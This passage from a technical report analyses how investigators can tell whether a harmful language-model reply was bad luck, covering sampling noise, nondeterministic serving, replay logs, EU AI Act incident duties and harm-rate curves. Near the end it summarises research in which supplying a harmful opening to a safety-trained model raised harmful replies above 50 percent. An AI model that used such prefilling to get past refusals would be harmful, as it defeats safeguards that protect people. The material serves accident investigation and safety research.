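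Rerunning the model with the original seed is a simpler method, but Chatzi and colleagues note that it fails when the changed run starts from a text with a different number of tokens. Suppose a reply opened with "I can't" and continued with "but hypothetically", a phrase the model adds to 2 percent of its refusals. Treat each part as one token, chosen with one random number. The first number was 0.60, and the second was 0.99, which fell in the top 2 percent of the line and selected the phrase. To find out whether the reply would have continued the same way after "I won't", an investigator supplies that opening and runs the model from the original seed. The software draws no random number for text it receives as input, so it uses 0.60 to choose what follows. The model gives a plain refusal, and she concludes that the wording of the opening made the difference. If the model adds the phrase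 equally often after "I won't", she is wrong, because the number for that step was 0.99, which would have selected the phrase again.

Saving the state at each step solves this problem, but the noise can still become misaligned when the text changes length. If the regenerated text uses three tokens where the original used two, every later token comes one step later and is sampled with the noise originally used for the token after it. From then on, the fixed-noise reply is little better than a fresh sample as evidence of what would have happened. Sentences that mean the same thing often differ in length, so the method is most informative about the text just after the change and less informative about text further on.

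### Working out the noise afterwards

Usually nobody has saved the generator's state. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer possible noise values from the text alone, given access to the model that wrote it. At each step, the method uses the model's logits to draw a plausible total (logit plus noise) for the chosen token from its known distribution. It then draws a lower total for every other token and subtracts the logits from all the totals. This leaves a set of noise values that would have produced exactly the observed text. Many such sets exist, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual replies with their probabilities, whereas a saved state gives only one reply.

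Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test ways of editing a model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older open model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris without changing anything else. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the Louvre in Paris, inferred the sampling noise, and reused it with the edited model. The museum was in Rome in 54.6 percent of the new sentences and still in Paris in 45.4 percent. The edit also changed other details. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

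The edited model would probably write "Paris" less than 45.4 percent of the time in fresh runs, because the replayed noise came from sentences in which "Paris" had been sampled and so favored that word. The same caution applies to any harmful reply that an investigator replays through a corrected model. She chose the reply because it was harmful, so its noise favors harm.

Two papers from 2026 apply these methods outside the study of language models. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider an agent that sets up a mobile phone network from an operator's written instructions. The operator then asks what would have happened if the instructions had been different. The agent's own noise is recorded, but the phone network's randomness, such as bursts of traffic, is not. The researchers train a second neural network to infer that randomness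 from the phone network's measured performance, then replay both kinds of noise under the new instructions. Across 100 test cases, their average error in predicting data throughput was 0.15, against 0.28 for a fresh run, even though the fresh run used the full network emulator and the replay used a simplified copy. They took the correct answer to be a run of the emulator under the new instructions with the same random seed. The experiment therefore shows that replaying inferred noise predicts the outcome of replaying the real noise, but the researchers assumed, and did not test, that replaying the real noise is the right way to find out what would have happened.

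*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses inferred noise to give schoolchildren and university students improved versions of their essays that stay close to their own work. The method infers the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay, scales it down, and replays it while the model writes the improved version. Without any extra training of the model, the replayed noise raised similarity to the original from 0.314 to 0.560 on one set of essays. The students did not write their essays by sampling with Gumbel noise, and McNichols and colleagues say that the Gumbel-max model was their choice rather than a structure they discovered. Inferred noise can therefore help keep two texts alike even when no such noise produced the original.

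### Three tokens and four answers

What would have happened with a different prompt can depend heavily on the sampler. For example, a model can produce token A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and it produces B, which is harmful. With a safer prompt, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

If the sampler places the tokens along the line from 0 to 1 in the order A, B, C, then B originally covered 0.6 to 0.8, and the random number that produced B must have been in that range. Under the new prompt, A covers 0 to 0.4, B covers 0.4 to 0.6 and C covers 0.6 to 1. The same random number now gives C, whatever its exact value.

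If the order is B, A, C, then B covers 0 to 0.2 both before and after the change, so the same random number gives B again. Of the six possible orders, four are certain to give B and two are certain to give C.

With Gumbel-max, the answer depends on how narrowly B won. The Gumbel-max rule is equivalent to a race in which each token arrives after a random waiting time, at a rate equal to its probability, and the first to arrive wins. Suppose B arrived at time t, before C. Doubling C's probability halves its arrival time, so C now beats B only if it would originally have arrived before 2t. A's probability fell, so A arrives later than before and still loses. C's original rate was 0.2, so the chance that it would not have arrived between t and 2t is exp(−0.2t). The three probabilities add up to 1, so the winning time t has a rate of 1, and averaging over t gives 1/(1 + 0.2), or 5/6. Gumbel-max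 therefore gives B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6.

| Method | A | B (harmful) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, order A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same number, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same noise, Gumbel-max | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Fresh run | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Depending on the method, the safer prompt would have prevented this harm for certain, with a probability of 80 percent or 17 percent, or not at all. All four rows describe the same model with the same probabilities for each prompt. Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data on the model's outputs can determine it. Oberst and Sontag make the same point with a different example. Even after running the model a billion times with each prompt, an engineer would have to look at the sampler's code to know which of the first three rows is right.

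### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag offer a principle for choosing between samplers, called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler produced token a, and a change to the prompt or the model alters the probabilities. Under this principle, the sampler may now produce a different token b from the same noise only if the change multiplied b's probability by more than it multiplied a's.

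In one example of a violation of stability, an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The second outcome occurred without the intervention. If the sampler gives each outcome a segment of the line from 0 to 1, in numerical order and with length equal to its probability, the same random number gives the third outcome after the intervention. This is an odd result, because the intervention made the third outcome less likely and left the probability of the second unchanged. A stable sampler never makes this switch, and Gumbel-max is stable.

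Stability is enough to determine the counterfactual probabilities when there are only two outcomes, but not when there are three. In the example above, the safer prompt multiplied the probability of A by 0.67, of B by 1 and of C by 2. Stability rules out A but doesn't determine whether the outcome would have been B or C. Both orders in the table satisfy stability, yet they give opposite answers.

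Other researchers have found more general problems. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) shows that Gumbel-max is not the only stable model, and that stability sometimes permits conclusions it was meant to exclude. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) gives an example where Gumbel-max goes further than stability requires. Three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one occurs. A change then makes the middle one impossible and gives the others probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability permits either of the remaining outcomes, but Gumbel-max gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers says that nothing in the actual observation supports this tilt toward the third outcome.

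Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max by linking it to a theory of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In that theory, each option has a fixed appeal, independent random noise from the same distribution is added to each, and the person takes the option with the highest total. They prove that if a sampler works this way and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the sampler works this way, which is the point in dispute. A server that lays tokens along a line does not add noise to each token, and a theory of how people choose is not evidence of how a server samples.

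Whether a particular sampler is stable is a fact that a programmer can check by reading the code. Stability becomes a convention when someone assumes it for a model whose sampler is unknown, or substitutes a stable sampler for the analysis. This convention can suit a writer who changes one word of a story and wants the rest to stay close to the original. It is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a small change of prompt would have prevented a harm, because it biases the answer toward the harm happening anyway. Beckers makes this objection about explanations in general, since a good explanation often consists of a small change to the input that makes a large difference to the output. The convention also affects judgments of blame. For example, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) builds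 it into a method for dividing responsibility among several agents.

Replaying the same noise is harder to interpret for agents, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a text game in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. They ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. The noise that favored the token "2" in the woods also favors it in the jungle, so the cautious agent becomes reckless only because the options are numbered differently. They propose carrying over the meaning of the choice instead of the token. A person or a second model labels the observed action as cautious. The method then works out how likely a cautious action is in the new situation, given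 that observation, and picks an action that fits. In tests on a text game, short biographies and online comments, this preserved the meaning of the original action better than replaying token noise did. It also needs only ordinary access to the model. But the analyst chooses the labels, so the method replaces a decision about the sampler with a decision about which features of an action matter.

### Is there a fact about a draw that nobody made?

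So far we have assumed that the noise had definite values, whether or not anyone recorded them. Suppose instead that the sampler's choices are pure chance, with no underlying values that determine them. The safer prompt was never used, so the draw that would have followed it never took place. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is a fact about how such a draw would have come out.

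The principle in dispute, conditional excluded middle, is that for any supposition and any outcome, either the outcome would have occurred under the supposition or it would not have. Robert Stalnaker defended this principle. On his theory, "if the prompt had been safer, the reply would have been C" is true if the reply is C in the possible world most like ours in which the prompt was safer. If several worlds tie for most like ours, the sentence may be neither true nor false, but "it would have been C or it would not have been C" is still true.

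David Lewis rejected the principle because he allowed several worlds to tie as the most similar to ours. Among the closest worlds with a safer prompt, some contain A, some B and some C. For Lewis, an outcome would have happened only if it happens in all of the closest worlds, so it is false that the reply would have been C and also false that it would have been something else. We can truly say that it might have been C, which Lewis defined as denying that it would have been something else.

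Alan Hájek uses this reasoning to argue that most of the counterfactuals people assert are false. If a dropped cup has a tiny chance of flying sideways, as quantum physics seems to imply, then it might not have fallen, and so it is false that it would have fallen. He accepts that similar claims about what would very probably have happened are true. The argument is hard to avoid for language models, because softmax without truncation gives every token some probability. If Hájek is right, an engineer who says that a better prompt would have prevented the harm is saying something false, unless she adds "very probably" and preferably gives the probability.

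John Hawthorne discussed the same problem in 2005 and took seriously a solution closer to Stalnaker's view, that exactly one of the possible outcomes may be the one that would have happened, even though nothing in actual history determines which. Everyday counterfactuals could then be true. This view requires many facts that no evidence could ever reveal, and Hájek has argued against believing in them. The dispute makes little practical difference to an investigator. Even if there is a hidden fact about what the model would have said, she can do no better than assign each possible output the probability the model gives it, which she can estimate by resampling.

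Beckers starts from Lewis and arrives at resampling. The rule is that an event keeps its actual result in the imagined situation if all its causes are unchanged, and otherwise its result is drawn again according to its chances. Every token in a reply depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt means that every token is drawn again. We can therefore find out what might have happened by running the model again with the new prompt. This works for any model that a user can query, including those whose samplers are secret.

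A case that philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser gives the rule intuitive support. Someone offers you a bet that a truly random coin will land heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems right to say that if you had taken the bet, you would have won. Your bet would not have influenced the coin, so it would still have landed heads.

But the same rule can support fixing the noise. If the machine first produces a random number and then uses it to choose a token, the prompt influences the token but not the number. The number is like the coin, and would still have been 0.97 had the prompt been different. Beckers gets the opposite result by leaving the number out of the causal model and treating the token itself as the chance event. So whether to fix the noise depends more on whether the machine makes a separate draw that the prompt doesn't affect than on whether the draw is truly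 random. The case for holding a number fixed is the same whether it comes from a radioactive source or an algorithm.

A pseudorandom generator makes a difference when the changed reply is longer than the original and so needs random numbers that the original run never used. The generator's state already determines what those numbers would be. With a radioactive source they are not determined in advance, so the philosophers' problem applies in full to those extra steps.

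Determinism also creates a difficulty, which Beckers illustrates with a sampler that takes its seed from the clock. If someone runs the model on a Tuesday, then on a literal reading of the machine, the most likely output with a different prompt may depend on whether it is still Tuesday or is now Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the question. Even changing the prompt can change the seed, because a user who adds the word "please" takes longer to type and sends the request a moment later. An investigator who keeps the original seed is therefore describing a situation in which the prompt changed but the time of the request did not, which is not what would literally have happened.

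Beckers concludes that we should ignore the generator and treat the draws as the chance events they stand in for. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a prompt tends to do. It is less convincing for an investigator who is asking about one occasion and knows which number was drawn and which sampler was used. Once the draw is known, the generator's being designed to imitate chance is no reason to treat that draw as uncertain.

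### How far the choice of sampler can change the verdict

In some cases the choice of sampler doesn't matter, and we can identify them with a simple limit. Suppose a change lowers a token's probability from p to q. After the change, at most a share q of all possible noise produces the token. So of the occasions on which the model originally produced the token, at most q/p would have produced it again, whatever the sampler.

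Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the running example cuts the probability of "Sure" from 0.047 to 0.0025. At most about 5 percent of the replies that opened with "Sure" would still have done so. An investigator who doesn't know the sampler or the seed can therefore still be 95 percent confident that the lower temperature would have changed this opening. The investigator can be even more confident that opening with "I can't" would have prevented the harm. Harm follows "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "I can't" with probability 0.01, so at most about 1 percent of the later noise that led from "Sure" to harm could also have led from "I can't" to harm.

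Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 cuts the probability of "Sure" only from 0.047 to 0.034. At most 73 percent of the random numbers that gave "Sure" would still give it, and the true share could be as low as zero. With just two candidates, a sampler that lays them along a line reaches the full 73 percent. But in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, "Sure" might cover the stretch from 0.700 to 0.747. If the lower temperature makes the tokens before it slightly more probable in total, its stretch could move to between 0.750 and 0.784. All the numbers that used to give "Sure" would then give whatever token comes before it in the vocabulary, which may have nothing to do with refusing or complying.

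When the limit is this loose, a fixed-noise result mostly reflects an implementation detail. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that exact limits over all compatible causal models often run from 0 to 1, as they do for token B in the three-token example. It proposes extra assumptions to narrow them, but those assumptions also need to be justified.

Averages over many cases are more reliable than conclusions about single cases. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest with the same noise. Men and women had the same median income in the original records. Yet when men were changed to women, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when women were changed to men, most stayed the same or rose. The number of people whose income would have fallen depends on the sampler,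 but the average change does not, because over enough cases the reused noise is equivalent to ordinary noise. Reusing it only reduces random variation in the comparison.

An investigator can trust a replay of a single harmful reply as an account of the machine if she has the saved state and uses the same sampler as the server. If she replays the noise through a Gumbel-max sampler that the server never ran, she learns about a different machine with the same probabilities. Even from a faithful replay, she may learn little about whether a safer prompt or a lower temperature was worth having. In the three-token example, the company could change the verdict from "the safer prompt would have prevented this" to "the safer prompt would have made no difference" by listing its vocabulary in another order, and users would see no change in the model's behavior.

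## Can the run that caused harm be repeated exactly?

An investigator who has the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator should be able to reproduce the harmful reply token for token. In practice, exact replay often fails because a server can compute slightly different logits each time it processes the same text.

In the running example, "I can't" covers the line from 0 to 0.953 because its logit is 3 higher than that of "Sure". If rounding makes the gap 3.125 on another run, the boundary moves to 0.958. A random number of 0.97 gives "Sure" on both runs, but 0.955 gives "Sure" on the first run and "I can't" on the second.

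### How other users' traffic changes the arithmetic

Many models compute in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number and keeps only two or three significant digits. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

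The order in which numbers are added depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor (GPU). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the batch size can change the order, using a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the work between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each unit takes whole requests, and the unit handling this one computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

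Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the kernels language models normally use give identical results whenever they process an identical batch. It concluded that the variation mostly does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *BlockLock*. They repeatedly ran a single prompt alone on an Nvidia H100 GPU, always taking the top token, and got two or three different texts until they switched off the default attention kernel.

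### From a rounding error to a different reply

At temperature zero, a rounding error changes the text only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, a logit at step 280 came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, the smallest change BF16 allows at that size. This reversed the order of the top two tokens, so the model chose a different token and computed the rest of the output from a different text.

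Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and more differences followed. The most common text appeared 78 times, so a second run had less than an 8 percent chance of reproducing the first.

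Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers to the same question typically had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The figures were 2 points and 119 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length and so has far fewer near-ties between tokens that can go the other way.

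Both kinds of variation disappeared on that set of problems with FP32, which uses 32 bits for each number, though small differences remained on other sets. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing the arithmetic in 32.

Most of these differences are harmless changes of wording, but some change what a system does. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues cite a test in which changing the shape of the batch made a model issue a different command to an outside program for 2 of 188 requests. Refusals can flip in the same way, as a later section describes. If a changed command did damage, a stranger's request could be an actual cause of it under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because without that request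 the model would have chosen the other token in the near-tie. Nobody would blame the stranger, and the server's operator would probably have no record of the connection.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower than standard software, however. A server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

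By late 2026, anyone running an open-weight model could switch on something similar, using the deterministic mode in either of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. According to *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode is still in beta and off by default, but it works with seeded sampling at ordinary temperatures, and vLLM's developers have tested it on dozens of models. vLLM's documentation once listed only Nvidia's newest server GPUs as supported, but it now includes older Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD and Intel.

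These modes still slow down a busy service. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs each and found that the deterministic modes took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as the standard mode in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56 percent. It suggests this is one reason operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

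Newer designs slow the model down much less. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the software from choosing between them according to the batch, which adds 4 to 17 percent to the time per token. Qi and colleagues hold the shape of the batch fixed around the requests that need protection, and one version of their method takes less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, and its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal. Much of this work is motivated by reinforcement learning rather than by accidents. The training software has to recompute the probabilities of text that the serving software generated, and training can collapse if the two sets of probabilities differ. Accident investigators may therefore get reproducible models as a by-product.

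Even a deterministic server can repeat a run exactly only on matching hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs matched bit for bit, but that the logits differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and the older A100. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share a model. A provider that upgrades its servers between the incident and the investigation may be unable to reproduce the reply, even if it kept the model.

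### What an investigator needs on file

Xin and colleagues express a reply as a function, y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B), where x is the prompt, s is the seed, M is the model's code and weights, D is the hardware and serving software, T (not the temperature) is a set of fixed kernel choices, and B is the state of the batch. Deterministic serving removes the influence of B. On an ordinary server, an exact replay would require a record of the batch at every step, including how many other requests it contained and how long they were.

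The rest of the log is easier to keep:

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A provider can put new weights behind an old name. |
| Prompt, as tokens | The input includes hidden instructions and formatting, and the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in different ways. |
| Tool results | A web page or database may have changed since the incident. |
| Sampling settings and sampler code | The same random number can select a different token under a different temperature, truncation rule or sampler. |
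| Generator state | The seed alone is not enough if several requests draw from one generator. |
| Numerical environment | The GPUs, software versions, number format and kernels all affect rounding. |
| Output tokens, with their log-probabilities | The investigator can find the first token at which the replay departs from the original, and see whether it was a near-tie. |

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens.

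The outside programs that an agent uses may also have random number generators. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They executed the agent's original commands without running the language model. With the declared seed and settings, only 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final result. When Liu and Lu reset the simulator's generator before every step, 68 matched.

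Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time on a login credential, but four runs left different data in the phone app's database. In another run, two replays passed every check. Both were then given the same further command, a request for a password reset code, and printed the same response, but the command left different data in their databases because their generators were in different hidden states. An investigator may therefore not discover that a log is incomplete until they try to continue the run from its end.

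Some recorders avoid these problems by storing every response from the model and the tools and playing them back. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) reliably reconstructs what the agent did this way, but because playback doesn't run the model, it can't confirm that the model would produce those responses again. Stored tool results also may not cover what the agent asks for once an investigator changes something. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses is no use if the agent asks a question it didn't ask the first time.

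### What providers disclose and what the law requires

Users of a hosted model can obtain very little of this log. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic", log-probabilities on request, and a code called the system fingerprint. According to OpenAI's guide to the seed, the fingerprint identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind a reply. If the fingerprint changes, a replay may fail, and the user can't use it to find out what changed or to restore the old configuration. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that replies still commonly vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

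In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer complains that the company's newer Responses interface lacks the deprecated seed setting. In practice, only the provider could replay a harmful reply from a leading closed model, and only if it had kept the records.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Neither article mentions seeds or generator states, and neither applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its official text on EUR-Lex postpones both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety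 law.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days for the most serious disruptions. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Because a reasonable likelihood is enough to require a report, a provider can't wait for a successful replay before it reports.

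Lawyers and policy analysts differ on whether Article 73 already binds anyone. The Omnibus kept the article's start date of 2 August 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force for AI in certain regulated products. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the Omnibus became law, counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties that faced delay. Since August 2025, a separate article has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but not to keep what is needed to repeat a run exactly.

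### Testing a reply against a claimed seed

When an exact replay fails because of rounding, an investigator can still test whether the reply fits the model and seed that supposedly produced it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this without generating a new reply:

1. Feed the prompt and the finished reply to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position from the tokens that actually came before.
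2. Recreate the sampling noise from the claimed seed.
3. Work out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position, and compare it with the token in the reply.

A mismatch at one position doesn't affect the comparison at later positions, because each position starts from the original text. The method assumes a Gumbel-max sampler. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use this sampler because it runs faster on GPUs than laying tokens along a line. For those servers, a fixed-noise counterfactual with Gumbel noise can describe the sampling process that actually ran, if the investigator has the original noise.

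The score for each token is

δ = [ℓ(t̂) + T·g(t̂)] − [ℓ(t\*) + T·g(t\*)]

where ℓ is a token's logit, g is its noise, T is the temperature, t̂ is the token that the checker would have chosen, and t\* is the token in the reply. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. In the running example, "Sure" needs noise more than 3 higher than that of "I can't" to win at T = 1. If the claimed seed makes it 2.9 higher, δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the seed makes it 1 lower, δ is 4, and the investigator should suspect that the seed, the settings or the transcript is wrong.

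More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. But if exactly 98 percent matched and the mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full only about 13 percent of the time. A token-by-token test can therefore succeed when an exact replay fails.

Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over many tokens and compare the result with scores from honest runs. For two models with 8 billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting smaller deviations took thousands of tokens. For a larger model checked on different GPUs, the basic test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The test therefore provides good evidence about which model and seed produced a long reply, but weaker evidence for a short one.

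Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for a tolerance. *Sable* (2026) proves that a model's computation was correct to the last bit. The verifier recomputes the seed and random values and checks the proof against a commitment to particular weights. Earlier proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

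### What an exact replay proves

A successful exact replay proves that the model produces the recorded reply from the recorded prompt, settings and random numbers. This makes a forged transcript or a temporary hardware fault a very unlikely explanation, and it means the log contains everything needed to determine the reply.

An exact repeat also gives the investigator a control for further experiments. Suppose she lowers the temperature, keeps the same random numbers and gets a harmless reply. If repeating the run unchanged reliably returns the original text, she can attribute the difference to the temperature. Otherwise, the difference may have come from the batch size.

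Replaying a run doesn't show how likely its reply was. The right seed reproduces a reply that occurs once in a million runs as reliably as one that occurs once in twenty. Someone could try 100,000 seeds and publish the only one that leads to harm, and everyone who repeated that run exactly would get the same harmful reply.

Saved log-probabilities help only a little. They would show that "Sure" had a probability of 0.047, but multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of one exact wording. If a response has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, its probability is below one in 10^66, and an ordinary refusal of the same length might be that improbable too. The harm rate is the total probability of all harmful wordings. An investigator can estimate it by resampling, which requires the model, the prompt and the settings, but not the seed.

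Replaying a run exactly does not explain the harm. The replay produces the same reply whether the main problem was the prompt, the temperature or the training. The investigator has to change one of these to find out what difference it made.

A failed replay proves even less, because a genuine transcript will often fail to reproduce on an ordinary server. A company therefore can't dismiss a user's screenshot of a harmful reply just because its engineers entered the same prompt and seed and got a refusal.

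## Which of the many draws in a reply decided the harm?

A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, most of which affect only minor wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "But" or "However". Resampling from the prompt gives the harm rate for the reply as a whole. An investigator can also resample from points inside the reply to find where the harm became likely.

### The harm rate along a reply

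The basic method has four steps:

1. Cut the finished reply after its first token, after its second, and so on.
2. From each cut, let the model write many new continuations with fresh random numbers.
3. Have a person or a second model judge which of the completed replies are harmful.
4. Plot the harmful share against the position of the cut, and look for jumps.

The share at each cut estimates the probability of harm given the text so far. It averages over all later random numbers, so, unlike a fixed-noise counterfactual, it doesn't depend on how the sampler turns those numbers into tokens.

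Call the harm rate before any draw h_0 and the rate after t tokens h_t. In the running example, h_0 is 0.052, and "Sure" raises the rate to 0.90. Over the remaining tokens it reaches 1, because this reply did contain the instructions. The two changes, 0.848 and 0.10, add up to 0.948. Any other route to harm gives the same total, because the rates in between cancel out:

(h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_n − h_(n−1)) = 1 − h_0

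The table applies this to three harmful replies from earlier in the report.

| Reply | Harm rate at each stage | Changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then the instructions | 0.052, 0.90, 1 | +0.848, +0.10 | 0.948 |
| "I can't", "but hypothetically", then the instructions | 0.052, 0.01, 0.50, 1 | −0.042, +0.49, +0.50 | 0.948 |
| "Sure", a change of mind, then background containing the instructions | 0.052, 0.90, 0.01, 1 | +0.848, −0.89, +0.99 | 0.948 |

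In each case, the prompt, the weights and the sampling settings gave a 0.052 probability of harm before any draw, and the draws added the remaining 0.948. If a manipulative prompt led to harm 95 percent of the time, the draws in a harmful reply would add only 0.05.

The expected change in the harm rate from any draw is zero. The first draw, for example, has a 4.7 percent chance of raising the rate by 0.848 and a 95.3 percent chance of lowering it by 0.042. A likely token therefore can't change the rate much. The rate before a draw is an average of the rate after the chosen token, weighted by its probability p, and the rate after the alternatives, weighted by 1 − p. Drawing the token changes the rate by 1 − p times the difference between those two rates, so the change is at most 1 − p. "I can't" had a probability of 0.953, so it could not have lowered the harm rate by more than 0.047.

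### Why the biggest jump need not be the cause

The total of 0.948 measures how surprising the harm was, given the model. It isn't the share of the harm that was bad luck, because a safer model would have a higher total. If better training had made "Sure" almost impossible, the starting rate would have been about 0.01, and the draws would have contributed 0.99 to any harm that still occurred. The total also doesn't show whether the model should have been that dangerous to begin with.

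A single jump can also be misleading. In the third reply, the curve jumps by 0.848 at "Sure", although the reply does not follow through on that agreement. An investigator has to read the rest of the curve to see whether an increase lasted.

A small jump doesn't show that a token was unimportant, either. Suppose a manipulative prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99, and the harm rates after each opening stay the same. The harm rate starts at 0.891, and "Sure" raises it by only 0.009. Replacing "Sure" with "I can't" would still cut the rate from 0.90 to 0.01. The token matters as much as before, but the draw made little difference because almost any random number would have produced "Sure". An investigator needs to know both how far the draw moved the harm rate and what the rate would have been after other tokens.

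### How much the opening decides

In the running example, most of the danger is in the first token, and early chat models did behave roughly like this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two of these models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The researchers then made versions of the models without safety training begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma.

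Harmful openings had the opposite effect. When the researchers supplied the safety-trained models with the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the supplied text got longer. They suggest that this happens because few training examples begin by helping with a dangerous request and then switch to a refusal, and because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

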